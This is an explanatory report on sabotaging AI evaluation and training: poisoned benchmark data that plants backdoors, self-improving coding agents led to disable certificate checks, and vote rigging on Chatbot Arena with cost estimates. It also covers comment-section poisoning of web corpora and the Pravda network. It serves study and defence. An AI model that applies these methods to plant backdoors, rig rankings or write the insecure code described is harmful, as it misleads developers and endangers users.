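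In the main experiments, the success rates for Qwen and Gemma were never more than about 14 percentage points apart. The effects of the hidden preferences described earlier varied much more between models. A planted response to a clear cue may be easier for any model to learn than a faint preference. However, Qwen and Gemma were also trained with the same settings, whereas two rival developers would use different ones.

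### Whether developers would adopt the data

Wu and colleagues didn't test whether any developer would use such a dataset, and they note that reputation, cost and company policy also matter. Some of their score gains overstate how attractive the data would be in practice, because for MMLU and TweetEval they compared the poisoned model with one that had no extra training, whereas a real developer would compare the poisoned dataset with other datasets. A clean copy of the same data would probably do slightly better, since adding more poison reduced the gain on an untouched test. The attacker therefore needs good data to hide the poison in, but could copy a good public dataset and add a few hundred poisoned examples.

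Three of the five scenarios require the developer to train on test questions or paraphrases of them. Developers often do this by accident, as happened when three companies' models trained on tasks from SWE-bench Verified. But those tasks were presumably a tiny part of a huge corpus, whereas in the MMLU and TweetEval experiments the model trained only on the poisoned test. Training directly on the MMLU questions also raised scores from under 60% to about 99%, and most developers would suspect a leak if such a small model did so well.

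In the most worrying scenario, the attacker poisons only the training data, so the developer does nothing wrong. On MMLU, scores then rose by a believable 2.3 and 3.6 points, and the backdoor worked 95.8% and 100% of the time. Developers do use training data that comes with benchmarks. For example, many datasets draw on hendrycks_math, which is the training and test material of the mathematics benchmark MATH. Nobody has shown that hendrycks_math contains poison, but a poisoned collection with the same reputation could spread the same way.

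Wu and colleagues used models with only 3 billion and 4 billion parameters and ran each combination once. The FalseReject test is closest to commercial practice because it mixed the poison with 12,000 general examples, but a large developer would use far more data and usually train the model further afterwards. It is hard to predict from the pretraining studies how much of the effect would remain in a larger model.

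### Agents that rewrite themselves

A poisoned benchmark can also change an AI system without changing the underlying model. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) tests coding agents that edit their own scaffolding, meaning the prompts, tools and code around a fixed model. The attacker controls only the benchmark. In each round, the agent attempts the benchmark's tasks, studies a record of its attempts and changes its scaffolding. The system builds mainly on the versions that score best.

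Roesner and Kohno began with five security flaws that a benchmark might teach an agent to write:

- The program doesn't check whether a user may see a restricted record.
- The program runs untrusted text as code.
- The program follows a chain of web redirects but checks only the first address.
- The program doesn't check a website's security certificate.
- The program returns all its records when someone uses a hidden keyword.

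They first screened these flaws on an agent called the Darwin Gödel Machine, using two models. The first three flaws failed the screening. In some cases the model wrote the flaw even on clean tasks, so poisoning could add nothing. In others, the agent's plans for improving itself did not include the flaw.

The certificate flaw was the most successful. Every server in the poisoned benchmark had a certificate that the program couldn't verify, so the agent could pass only by turning the check off. Turning it off can be reasonable for a private test server, but on the open internet it lets someone who intercepts the connection read or alter the traffic. After several rounds, the researchers gave each agent ten ordinary tasks with valid certificates, three times each. The table shows how many solutions had the flaw in each poisoned run.

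| Agent | Model | Flawed solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, modified | gpt-oss-120b | 0 of 30, 0 of 30 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, modified | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 of 30, 30 of 30 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, modified | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 30, 0 of 30 |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 of 30, 30 of 30 |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30 |
| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30, 30 of 30 |

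Agents that improved themselves on a clean version of the benchmark never wrote the flaw. On the poisoned version, results depended on the model and the scaffolding. Sonnet 4.5 resisted the poisoning in the Darwin Gödel Machine, where it built tools that left the check on by default, but not in the other two systems. In one run, gpt-oss-120b wrote a tool that turned the check off by default and then never used it.

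The Darwin Gödel Machine was vulnerable only after Roesner and Kohno changed its instructions. The original instructions were to make general improvements and avoid fixes for particular tasks, and in early trials with them the agent produced no tools that could carry the flaw. The other two systems ran with their original instructions.

The hidden keyword mostly failed. Even though the tests required it, it got into only 12 of 30 solutions in one run of the modified Darwin Gödel Machine and none in another. Neither of the other two systems adopted it. Roesner and Kohno think the certificate flaw worked better because models have already learned the code for it and it doesn't break anything on ordinary tasks. They used these lessons to design benchmarks for two more flaws. One flaw, accepting digitally signed data without checking the signature, appeared in 43, 15 and 35 of 48 solutions from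 the three systems. The other, loading configuration files unsafely, appeared in 30, 9 and 23 of 30, though two systems used a less dangerous version.

Further rounds on a clean benchmark didn't remove the certificate flaw, and neither did a general security benchmark with an added certificate task. Only a benchmark written to penalise this particular flaw helped much, reducing flawed solutions to 8 of 30 in the Darwin Gödel Machine and to zero in the other two. A defender who doesn't know what the attacker planted couldn't write such a benchmark.

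A committee of three AI reviewers checks changes proposed by the Self-Improving Coding Agent, but it let the flaw through. In the run with Sonnet 4.5, the agent called the behaviour a "security anti-pattern" and proposed a fix, but the committee asked only for simpler guidance and the flaw stayed.

These experiments were small proofs of concept. The main benchmark had five tasks, all poisoned, and nobody has tested whether a few poisoned tasks among hundreds would have the same effect. The agents are research systems, and Roesner and Kohno know of no one using them to write production software. But developers do something similar by hand when they try several prompts or tools and keep the ones that score best.

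### How honest errors reach everyone's scores

No comparable experiment has measured how a sabotaged benchmark affects human developers' choices. Unintentional errors in benchmarks show how far a fault can spread, because everyone who runs a benchmark uses the same questions and answer key.

On 12 June 2026, the research group Epoch AI updated FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems written by experts, to address errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338, according to its page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Every score on the old version depended partly on the flawed problems.

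An error in a benchmark can affect some developers more than others. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in January 2026 Epoch found a fault in the program that graded one of the hardest problems. When it regraded the old answers, only those from OpenAI models, GPT-5 Pro and several versions of GPT-5.2, were correct. A second problem had a faulty statement, and only two versions of GPT-5.2 solved the corrected one. Each problem was worth about two percentage points, so fixing such errors can change one company's scores relative to its rivals'.

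MMLU had been in use for years before researchers measured its error rate. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimated that 6.49% of its questions contain errors, and found errors in more than 57% of the virology questions it checked. Some of these errors lower every developer's score by the same amount. Liang Yue and Eric Vance ran twelve models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 5,406 of the questions, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). On 69 questions, all twelve models gave the same answer, and it differed from the answer key. Experts could settle 63 of these, and the key was wrong on all 63. The models were right on 61, so the wrong keys lowered each model's score by about 1.1 percentage points.

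*From Small to Large* (2026) audited a medical benchmark and also found that faulty answer keys affected models' scores nearly uniformly. Claude Opus 5.5 checked 612 answer keys, mostly for questions that divided the leading models or that all twelve tested models had missed. A second reviewer, told to defend the published keys, still rejected 125. Removing those questions raised every model's score by two to three points but barely changed their ranking. Two DeepSeek models that had been tied ended up 0.3 points apart.

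Errors like these would matter little to a developer who only wants to know which model is best, but more to someone who needs to know whether a model is good enough for a purpose. A fault can also spread to later benchmarks. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Measuring what matters* found that 38% of benchmarks reuse earlier benchmarks or exams.

A poisoned benchmark can do further damage when people base decisions on its scores. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* warns that developers often rely on benchmark scores to allocate funding and research effort. The Olmo team used benchmark scores to choose its mix of pretraining data, so a benchmark that wrongly favoured one kind of text could have changed what the final model learned. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Fernandez-Llorca, 2025) points out that benchmarks play a growing role in regulation, so governments may be affected too.

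### What a deliberate error could do

A few errors chosen by an attacker could distort a benchmark's rankings more than many accidental ones. Suppose that, on a benchmark of 1,000 questions, model A gets 800 right and model B gets 790. The attacker finds six questions that A gets right and B gets wrong, and changes the answer key to B's answers. A now scores 794 and B scores 796, so the weaker model looks better to everyone who uses the benchmark. Changing six answers in the key at random would lower each model's score by about five points and leave A ahead.

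Six wrong answers in the key affect 0.6% of the questions, less than a tenth of the error rate estimated for MMLU. Yue and Vance looked for questions on which every model contradicts the key. That check would miss these six errors, because the attacker chose questions on which the models disagree. It also missed 51 of 85 errors that an earlier expert review had corrected. But the attacker would need a way to change the key, and would have to know in advance which models people will compare. Models released later would answer differently, so the six changes might have little effect.

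There is no clearly documented case of anyone sabotaging a public benchmark in these ways, and neither Wu and colleagues nor Roesner and Kohno report one. There is better evidence of developers gaming their own scores, including on voting leaderboards. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that sabotage hasn't happened, since a planted wrong key looks like a mistake and few benchmarks get a thorough audit. Most of the FrontierMath problems that Epoch AI repaired in June 2026 were from a set dated February 2025, so even a well-resourced group can take over a year to find ordinary errors. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, announced that Epoch AI had begun auditing AI benchmarks. Such audits could find a wrong answer key, planted or not, but would be less likely to find a backdoor in training data that a third party sells as a way to raise the score.

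## Simulated attacks on voting leaderboards and reputation scores

Several research groups have estimated how many false votes it takes to change a model's rank on Chatbot Arena. They added the votes to copies of the site's real voting records and recalculated the rankings, so the public leaderboard was never affected.

### How votes become ratings

Suppose models A and B have met 1,000 times and each has won 500 times. The Bradley-Terry model gives them equal ratings. An attacker then adds 100 votes for A, which makes the score 600 to 500. The best-fitting ratings now give A odds of 600 to 500, or 1.2 to 1, of beating B. On the scale that Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, describe, a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, so

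gap = 400 × log₁₀(600/500) ≈ 32 points

A statistician who assumed all 1,100 votes were honest would calculate a 95% confidence interval of about 11 to 52 points for this gap and conclude that A is better. Confidence intervals account for chance variation among honest voters, so they don't show whether votes were planted.

With three or more models, a vote can also help a model that isn't in the match. Suppose A, B and C have each played 1,000 matches against each of the others, all split evenly, and an attacker adds 100 votes for C over B. The best-fitting ratings then put C about 11 points above A, and B about 11 points below A. A now ranks above B, although it received no new votes. If C were instead far down the ranking, its gain would not affect A's rank.

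A's rating can also move relative to those of other models. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a win counts for more against a stronger opponent, so if A has played C much more often than B has, A's record looks better when C's rating rises. Min and colleagues point out that once a site has enough votes, matchups link every model to every other, directly or indirectly, so any new vote shifts all the ratings at least slightly.

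### Replaying the attacks on recorded votes

Because the models are anonymous, a dishonest voter first has to recognise the target. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, found that this was easy. With a well-chosen prompt, a simple classifier that counted the words in an answer could tell most target models from the 21 others tested with over 95% accuracy.

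They then simulated an attacker using 1,670,250 recorded votes from 477,322 users. The attacker recognised the target model correctly 95% of the time and voted only when that model seemed to be in the match. The site picks the two models at random, so most matches did not include the target.

| Change in rank | Model | False votes | Matches started |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental) | 696 | 45,000 |
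| 1st to 2nd | ChatGPT-4o | 557 | 35,000 |
| 3rd to 4th | GPT-4o | 3,125 | 196,000 |
| 5th to 1st | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | LLaMA-13B | 381 | 24,000 |

Huang, Nasr and colleagues write that moving a top model by one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes, which is true of six of the eight possible one-place moves among the top five. The two ways of making GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini swap places took 1,236 and 3,125 votes. GPT-4o already had 77,509 votes, far more than the others, and a rating based on more votes is harder to shift. Models near the bottom had fewer votes and were easier to move.

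Min and colleagues used the matches that this attacker wasted. Their attacker tried to identify both models in every match and cast whichever vote would most help the target, even when the target wasn't playing. They tested this on about 1.7 million recorded votes covering 129 models, with targets that started at around 92nd place. The table compares their attacker with one who abstained whenever the target was absent.

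| New matches | Places gained, voting only on the target | Places gained, voting on every match |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 | 5 |
| 20,000 | 5 | 10 |
| 50,000 | 13 | 21 to 22 |

The attack on every match even worked when the target never appeared in the new matches, raising it by five or six places.

The two groups' headline figures are not directly comparable because they count different things. Min and colleagues report that hundreds of votes can improve a ranking, counting every match the attacker takes part in. Huang, Nasr and colleagues say roughly a thousand, but count only the matches in which the attacker votes. When all the attacker's matches are counted, a one-place rise in their simulation took at least 10,000. The attack by Min and colleagues therefore needed far fewer matches, and the gap is much larger than the headline figures suggest. Some of the difference may come from the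 choice of targets, since Min and colleagues' main tests used models from the lower half of the ranking.

In those tests, the attacker also knew the names of all the models. In a more realistic test with 25 models and about 23,000 recorded votes, the attacker had to recognise the models from their answers. The four target models rose by an average of about five places if the attacker had the site's full voting records, and by about three if the attacker knew only the public ratings. Voting only on the target raised it by fewer than two places, even with perfect recognition.

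### What defences add to the cost

Huang, Nasr and colleagues told Chatbot Arena's operators about the problem in August 2024 and worked with them on defences. They estimate an attacker's cost as

cost = cost of learning to recognise the target + (accounts needed × price per account) + (actions × cost per action)

Without any defences, only the first term matters, and it is an estimated \$440 or less. This pays for sample answers from 30 models to 200 prompts, at about \$2.20 per prompt. The figure is a baseline, because the real site already had bot protection and limits on how fast people could vote.

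Requiring a login and limiting the number of actions per account would raise the second term. If each account could start 100 matches, moving the second-placed model to first would take 450 accounts. Huang, Nasr and colleagues don't estimate what an account would cost. Attackers can pay services to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, so CAPTCHAs raise the third term.

The site could also ignore votes on prompts that someone has used before. The attacker would then have to collect new sample answers for every match, at \$2.20 per match. For the 45,000 matches in the same example, that comes to about \$99,000.

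This last estimate is probably too high. It assumes that the attacker needs a separate classifier for each prompt, but Min and colleagues trained a single classifier that identified the right model out of 25 about 79% of the time on prompts that were not in its training data. Their attack still raised the target models' rankings when it used such prompts. A company promoting its own model could identify it even more easily, because it can log the model's answers or train the model to use a recognisable phrase.

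Filtering out suspicious votes weakens the attack but doesn't stop it. Min and colleagues tried discarding every vote in which a model with at least a 70% chance of winning lost. The attack still raised its targets by six or seven places, compared with ten without the filter. Such a filter would also discard many honest votes, since a model with a 70% chance of winning should lose 30% of the time. Removing those losses would exaggerate the differences between models. Statistical tests for unusual voters caught careless attackers but missed those who voted in line with the public ranking when the target was absent.

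The operators said in the January 2025 paper that they knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard. This is only weak evidence that nobody had tried, because the same tests would have missed a careful attacker.

### How few votes can decide first place

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, asked how many votes someone would have to delete from a leaderboard to change its top model. They estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and recalculated the ratings exactly. On a public sample of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, deleting two votes replaced one version of GPT-4 with another at the top.

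In both deleted votes, the second-placed model had lost to a much weaker one, ranked 43rd or 45th. As with the flipped preference labels described earlier, the most surprising results have the most influence on the ratings. A user who honestly preferred an odd answer can therefore affect the ratings more than dozens of users who voted as expected.

| Ranking | Votes or games | Deletions that changed first place |
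|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (human votes) | 57,477 | 2 |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 |
| MT-bench (human votes) | 3,355 | 92 |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 |

The basketball result suggests that this fragility has little to do with AI or with careless voters. When the top two in any ranking are nearly tied, a few results decide which comes first. MT-bench was the least fragile of the AI rankings. Huang, Shen and colleagues think this is because experts did the judging and the 80 questions were carefully designed. MT-bench also compared only six models, which may have left wider gaps between them.

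Outsiders can add votes but can't normally delete them. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) tested additions and reversals as well as deletions. On the same Chatbot Arena sample, they changed the top model by reversing three votes, deleting five or adding nine. These are upper limits on the number of votes needed, since Huang, Shen and colleagues needed only two deletions. In one version of the test, each added vote had to go to the model that already had the higher rating, and nine were still enough. Choosing which models to compare can therefore change the top model even if the higher-rated model wins every added comparison.

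Nine votes is far fewer than the hundreds in the earlier simulations, but the sample was about a thirtieth the size of the full record and the top two models were almost tied. Oyarhoseini and colleagues could also choose which models to compare, while a real voter has to take whatever pair the site offers.

Overtaking a model is also much easier than beating it by a clear margin. Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed about 13 times as many changes, on average, to put the promoted model's confidence interval entirely above its rival's. In the Chatbot Arena sample, for example, reversing one vote swapped the models in 22nd and 23rd place, but putting the lower one clearly ahead took 12 reversals. A developer who treats models with overlapping intervals as tied would be harder to fool with a handful of votes, though the 100 planted votes in the first example would still succeed.

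### Leaderboards that combine many tests

Many leaderboards combine a model's results on several tests instead of counting votes. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) treats these leaderboards as elections in which each test is a voter that ranks the models. A developer can "bribe" a voter by training on that test's questions. The paper calculates how many tests a developer would have to train on to put a given model first, assuming that training on a test gives a perfect score on it and changes nothing else. The table shows the median number of tests over all the models on each leaderboard.

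| Method of combining tests | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of scores | 13 | 16 |
| Median score | 12 | 23 |
| Pairwise majority (beats or ties each rival on at least half the tests) | 12 | 29 |
| Mean win rate | 22 | 44.5 |

A model's win rate on a task is the share of models that it matches or beats. Ranking models by average win rate is harder to rig than ranking them by average score. Suppose a model averages 40% over 24 tasks and the leader averages 72%. If a perfect score on one task is worth 1 point, the model is behind by 24 × 0.32 = 7.68 points in total. Training it to a perfect score on a task gains 0.6 points on average, so 13 tasks are enough to overtake the leader. Now suppose the same model has an average win rate of 50% and the leader has 95%. A perfect score raises the model's win rate on a task to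 100%, but the win rate on each untrained task still averages 50%. With more than two untrained tasks, the model's overall average would be below 95%, so its developer would have to train it on at least 22.

These medians describe typical models, most of which are far from the top. The choice of method matters less for strong models. On BIG-Bench Hard, about 1% of models could reach first place by training on five or fewer tasks when ranked by arithmetic mean, compared with about 0.5% when ranked by mean win rate.

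A model's mean win rate also depends on which other models are on the list, a weakness that the other methods largely avoid. Huang, Shen and colleagues cite earlier work showing that someone can raise a model's win rate by entering many slightly weaker near-copies of it. HELM, a benchmark suite that originally used mean win rate, switched to the mean score for its 2025 Capabilities leaderboard, partly because of this dependence.

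Gordienko and colleagues also prove that, when a leaderboard ranks models by mean win rate, finding the set of tests that takes the least effort to train on is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. This difficulty offers little practical protection, since standard software found exact answers for both leaderboards.

The analysis is about developers who cheat to benefit their own models, but it is also relevant to the poisoned datasets described in the previous section, which attract developers by raising a benchmark score. A dataset that raises the score on one test would raise a model's rank less on a leaderboard that uses mean win rate, so developers would have less reason to adopt it.

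### Private testing and unequal treatment

Singh and colleagues found companies testing multiple versions of a model privately on Chatbot Arena and publishing only the best result. This can raise a score as much as planted votes can. If a company tests 27 equally good versions and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. In the two-model example, an attacker would need more than 60 planted votes to get the same advantage.

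Singh and colleagues also found large differences in how often the site showed each company's models. They estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all match data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. This data is useful for training. In one experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%.

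The site had also stopped showing 205 of 243 public models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. Removing models can change how the others rank. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues deleted all the matches of the most influential model in their Chatbot Arena sample, 28 other models changed places, one by ten ranks.

Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, as they disclose. They began asking the operators about unequal treatment in November 2024. The next month the operators published a policy promising to show models at a consistent rate. Singh and colleagues report that the differences continued and that many private test versions still appeared. They recommended that the site publish every score, including those from private tests, and limit how many versions a company can test at once, perhaps to three.

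Private testing also makes manipulation harder to notice. A sudden rise caused by false votes would look much like one caused by a company publishing the best of many attempts.

### Using a leaderboard to spread a malicious model

An attacker could also try to get a harmful model onto a leaderboard so that people download it. In *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models*, Suri, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could carry a planted behaviour and still rank well. They fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B on the 198 questions of GPQA, a public science test, together with 100 poisoned examples. They did not submit the model, but worked out where it would have ranked on a leaderboard that uses GPQA.

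One version inserted a link to a fake shopping site in 89.9% of its summaries of product reviews and would have risen from 59th place to 27th. Another gave children's poems American themes in 83.0% of cases, whether or not the user asked for such themes, and would have reached 39th. Similar attacks on models for search, speech and images also worked, although the speech model would have fallen from 15th to 20th.

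For voting leaderboards, the researchers trained the shopping-link model to begin certain answers with a harmless phrase such as "product summary:". This let them identify the model every time in a simulated arena with 13 models. An attacker could then vote for it without building a classifier.

This is model poisoning rather than data poisoning, but it could affect several developers if they build on the malicious model. Suri and colleagues found that modified versions of existing models made up over a third of the 220 million monthly downloads of text-generation models on Hugging Face in May 2025. They did not test whether a planted behaviour would survive such modification, or measure how many more downloads a higher rank would bring.

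### Download counts and stars

Download counts and GitHub stars are easier to inflate than a Bradley-Terry rating, because every fake download or star adds one to the total. A fake vote raises a rating only if it involves the right models and favors the right one.

Suri and colleagues report that in May 2025, a compressed version of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, uploaded by an individual, had 304,000 downloads, compared with 316,000 for the original. Faking about 12,000 downloads could have made the copy look more popular than Microsoft's own model. They also report that the research model s1 had just over 10,000 downloads that month and more than 6,500 stars, so a few thousand fake downloads or stars would have greatly changed its apparent popularity.

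We can't tell from these totals, or from the simulations of leaderboard attacks, how many downloads or stars are already fake. If a coding agent chooses between software libraries by their star counts, the number of fake stars an attacker needs would depend on the gap between those counts. Obscure libraries would be the easiest to promote, as obscure films were in the MovieLens experiments.

### Whether developers act on these scores

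A false ranking can harm a model only if someone uses it to make a decision about that model. Meta's private testing before it released Llama 4 is the best evidence that developers do this, since the company would have had little reason to test if the scores didn't matter to it. Huang, Shen and colleagues cite technical reports on Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder as examples of developers using voting leaderboards to evaluate and design models.

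This evidence doesn't show how much the scores changed the finished models. A company might test many versions mainly to choose which one to advertise. Singh and colleagues note that the version on the leaderboard doesn't have to be the one the company offers to customers, so a high score could have no effect on the model people use.

False votes could also reach models through preference datasets that include Arena votes, but the number needed to move a ranking is probably too small to do those models much harm. A thousand false votes would be about 0.06% of the 1.67 million that Huang, Nasr and colleagues used. In the experiments with flipped safety labels, even flipping 5% of the labels at random did little harm. Votes meant to promote one company's model would mostly be random in this sense, because the attacker chooses an answer by which model wrote it, not by its content.

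An attacker who wanted to harm several developers' models would do better to vote for a kind of answer, such as one that flatters the user or recommends a certain product, than for a particular model. The attacker wouldn't need to recognise any model, and each vote would reward whichever developer's model behaved that way. Companies that used the scores to choose between private versions of their models might then all pick versions with the same fault. The simulations tested only attempts to promote or demote a single model, which could take customers from its rivals but give no reason to expect several models to fail together.

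## Evidence from the open web: what gets in and who is trying

Most of the experiments and simulations above assume that the attacker's data is already in the dataset. Researchers have tested that assumption for web data, first with expired domain names and Wikipedia edits and more recently with comment sections. Some people have also begun real attempts to corrupt AI systems. Nearly all the evidence about their success comes from chatbots that search the web, so it reveals little about whether they have changed what models learn in training.

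### Expired domains and timed edits

Carlini and colleagues studied ten large image datasets in 2022 and 2023. Publishers of such datasets usually list the images' web addresses instead of distributing copies. Developers then download the images, sometimes years later. By then some domain names have expired, and anyone who buys one can put different images at the listed addresses. For \$60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images.

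The researchers bought a few expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests without serving any images. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 images from LAION-400M (0.00025% of the dataset) on their own computers and trained an image-recognition model on the result. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time.

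They also looked for signs that somebody had already done this, by searching two of the datasets for domains whose owner and images had both changed. They found one, and its new owner was only showing advertisements.

Their main recommendation was to publish a cryptographic hash of every image, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Six of the ten datasets now include hashes, and the researchers added an optional check to the most popular download tool. The check also rejects images that have changed for innocent reasons, such as resizing. In one dataset of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Three datasets released after the paper's first version had no hashes.

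This attack wouldn't work on text corpora such as FineWeb, which contain the text itself, but a second attack would. Volunteers remove most vandalism from Wikipedia quickly, but developers train on snapshots that the site publishes twice a month. The snapshot software copied articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could have edited an article shortly before the software copied it. The snapshot would then have kept the false text even if a volunteer removed it from the live page an hour later.

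Carlini and colleagues estimated from records of past edits that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles this way. Estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. The team made no edits, and they expected bans and limits on editing to keep a real attacker well below these figures. They suggested that Wikipedia copy articles in random order, or wait a day before finalising a snapshot and include any corrections made in the meantime. Volunteers would catch about 90% of bad edits in a day, compared with 50% in five minutes. Researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness.

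### From a comment section to a training corpus

Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. Graf and colleagues studied a way into the rest of the web, through sites that let visitors post comments. Their method, called HalfLife, estimates the chance that a planted comment ends up in a finished corpus by multiplying the chances of getting through each step:

1. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl and detected comments on 3.4% of them.
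2. In saved copies of those pages, they replaced real comments with planted questions and answers that averaged 37.5 words. They then extracted the text with a tool that the Olmo team also used. It kept 71.9% of the planted comments.
3. They ran the extracted text through Dolma 3's filters. Of these pages, 28.8% passed the general rules on things like length and repetition, 40.4% of the remainder passed the English-language filter, and 47.1% of those passed the quality filter. Together that is 5.5%.

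The overall chance is therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned pages were enough to create a backdoor. To get that many into the corpus, an attacker would have to try about 250 / 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 pages, but could skip most of them because they have no comment section. About 4% of posted comments would survive (0.719 × 0.055), so the attacker would need to post roughly 6,300.

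That figure is based on the assumption that anyone can post in every comment section. In a larger sample of pages with comments, Graf and colleagues found that only 23% let people post without an account. If an attacker could use only those, the estimate would rise from 190,000 pages to more than 800,000. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million and consider it feasible with automated posting.

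Their experiment did not test moderators or spam filters, because the researchers posted comments only on test sites they had set up. It also used only one developer's filters, and a developer who strips out comments before training would get none of this poison. The researchers confirmed that removing duplicate documents made no difference, but the Olmo team also removes repeated passages. That might catch the same comment on hundreds of pages, unless the attacker varied the wording.

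A more basic problem is that a page with a planted comment contains much less poison than each of the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment, which averaged 1,680 tokens. A comment of 37.5 words is about 50 tokens, and the rest of the page is about something else. So 250 comments would supply about 12,500 tokens of poison, or 3% of the amount in that experiment. Matching that amount would take about 8,400 surviving comments, so the attacker would have to post more than 200,000. It isn't clear that the total number of tokens determines whether the attack works, but the 250 short documents that Hu and colleagues tried had no effect after post-training.

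Advertisements turned out not to be a practical way for an attacker to get text into Common Crawl, even though anyone can pay to place them on thousands of other people's pages. Most online adverts load after the page does, and Common Crawl saves the page before that happens. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in the crawl and found no text adverts. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most of the adverts appeared, but in separate frames whose text didn't become part of the page. None of the text they could extract came from an advertiser.

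### Poison that survives rewriting

Some developers have an AI model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. To test whether poison survives this rewriting, Graf and colleagues planted four kinds in pages that had passed the filters, then had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each page a paragraph at a time.

| Planted text | Share of pages where it survived |
|---|---|
| Claim that one company is better than another | 65.3% |
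| Trigger followed by a harmful answer | 6.7% (trigger), 70.0% (harmful content) |
| Trigger followed by random characters | 1.2% |
| Trigger followed by a repeated instruction | 1.0% |

Rewriting would therefore protect a developer quite well against backdoors of this sort, but much less against an ordinary false claim. The trigger in this test was a meaningless string, which a paraphrasing model is likely to drop. An ordinary phrase, like the file paths that Hu and colleagues used, might survive more often.

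### Effects on trained models

Graf and colleagues then tested whether such comments would change a model, using the planted company preferences described earlier. Unpoisoned models favoured the promoted company in 51% to 57% of test items. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added to this rate, before and after instruction tuning on clean data.

| Model size | Before tuning, 0.001% poison | Before tuning, 0.1% poison | After tuning, 0.001% poison | After tuning, 0.1% poison |
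|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65M | 3.0 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| 150M | 4.7 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| 260M | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 709M | 11.1 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 1.3B | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

The base models clearly absorbed the preference, even at the lowest dose. After tuning, the two largest models showed so little of it that the remainder could be chance, with only 20 test items for each of three pairs of companies. These figures are for poison written as chats between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily spot. When the poison was plain sentences without labels, the effect on the 1.3-billion-parameter model was 18.2 points before tuning and slightly below zero afterwards.

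In a commercial-scale corpus the size of Olmo 3's, even the lowest dose would require about 1.2 million surviving comments. At a survival rate of 4%, the attacker would have to post about 30 million, though far fewer might be enough for an obscure subject.

### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected campaign is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators in dozens of languages. According to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), the network publishes about 3.6 million articles a year, yet one of its English-language sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, suspected that the articles were meant for AI systems and called the tactic "LLM grooming". Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign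 disinformation, traced the network to an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea and found that it tried to raise its sites' search rankings. These findings don't prove that its owners were targeting chatbots, since ordinary propagandists also want high search rankings.

NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It used three prompts for each claim: a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and an attempt to get the chatbot to produce misinformation. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.55% of the 450 responses, refuted it in 48.22%, and gave no useful answer in the rest.

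Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a much lower figure six weeks later. They asked four chatbots 13 questions, four times each in Manchester and four times each in Bern. Five questions came from NewsGuard's audit, five closely matched obscure stories on Pravda sites, and three were about widely debunked claims.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
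|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Responses | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated the false claim | 33.55% | 5% |
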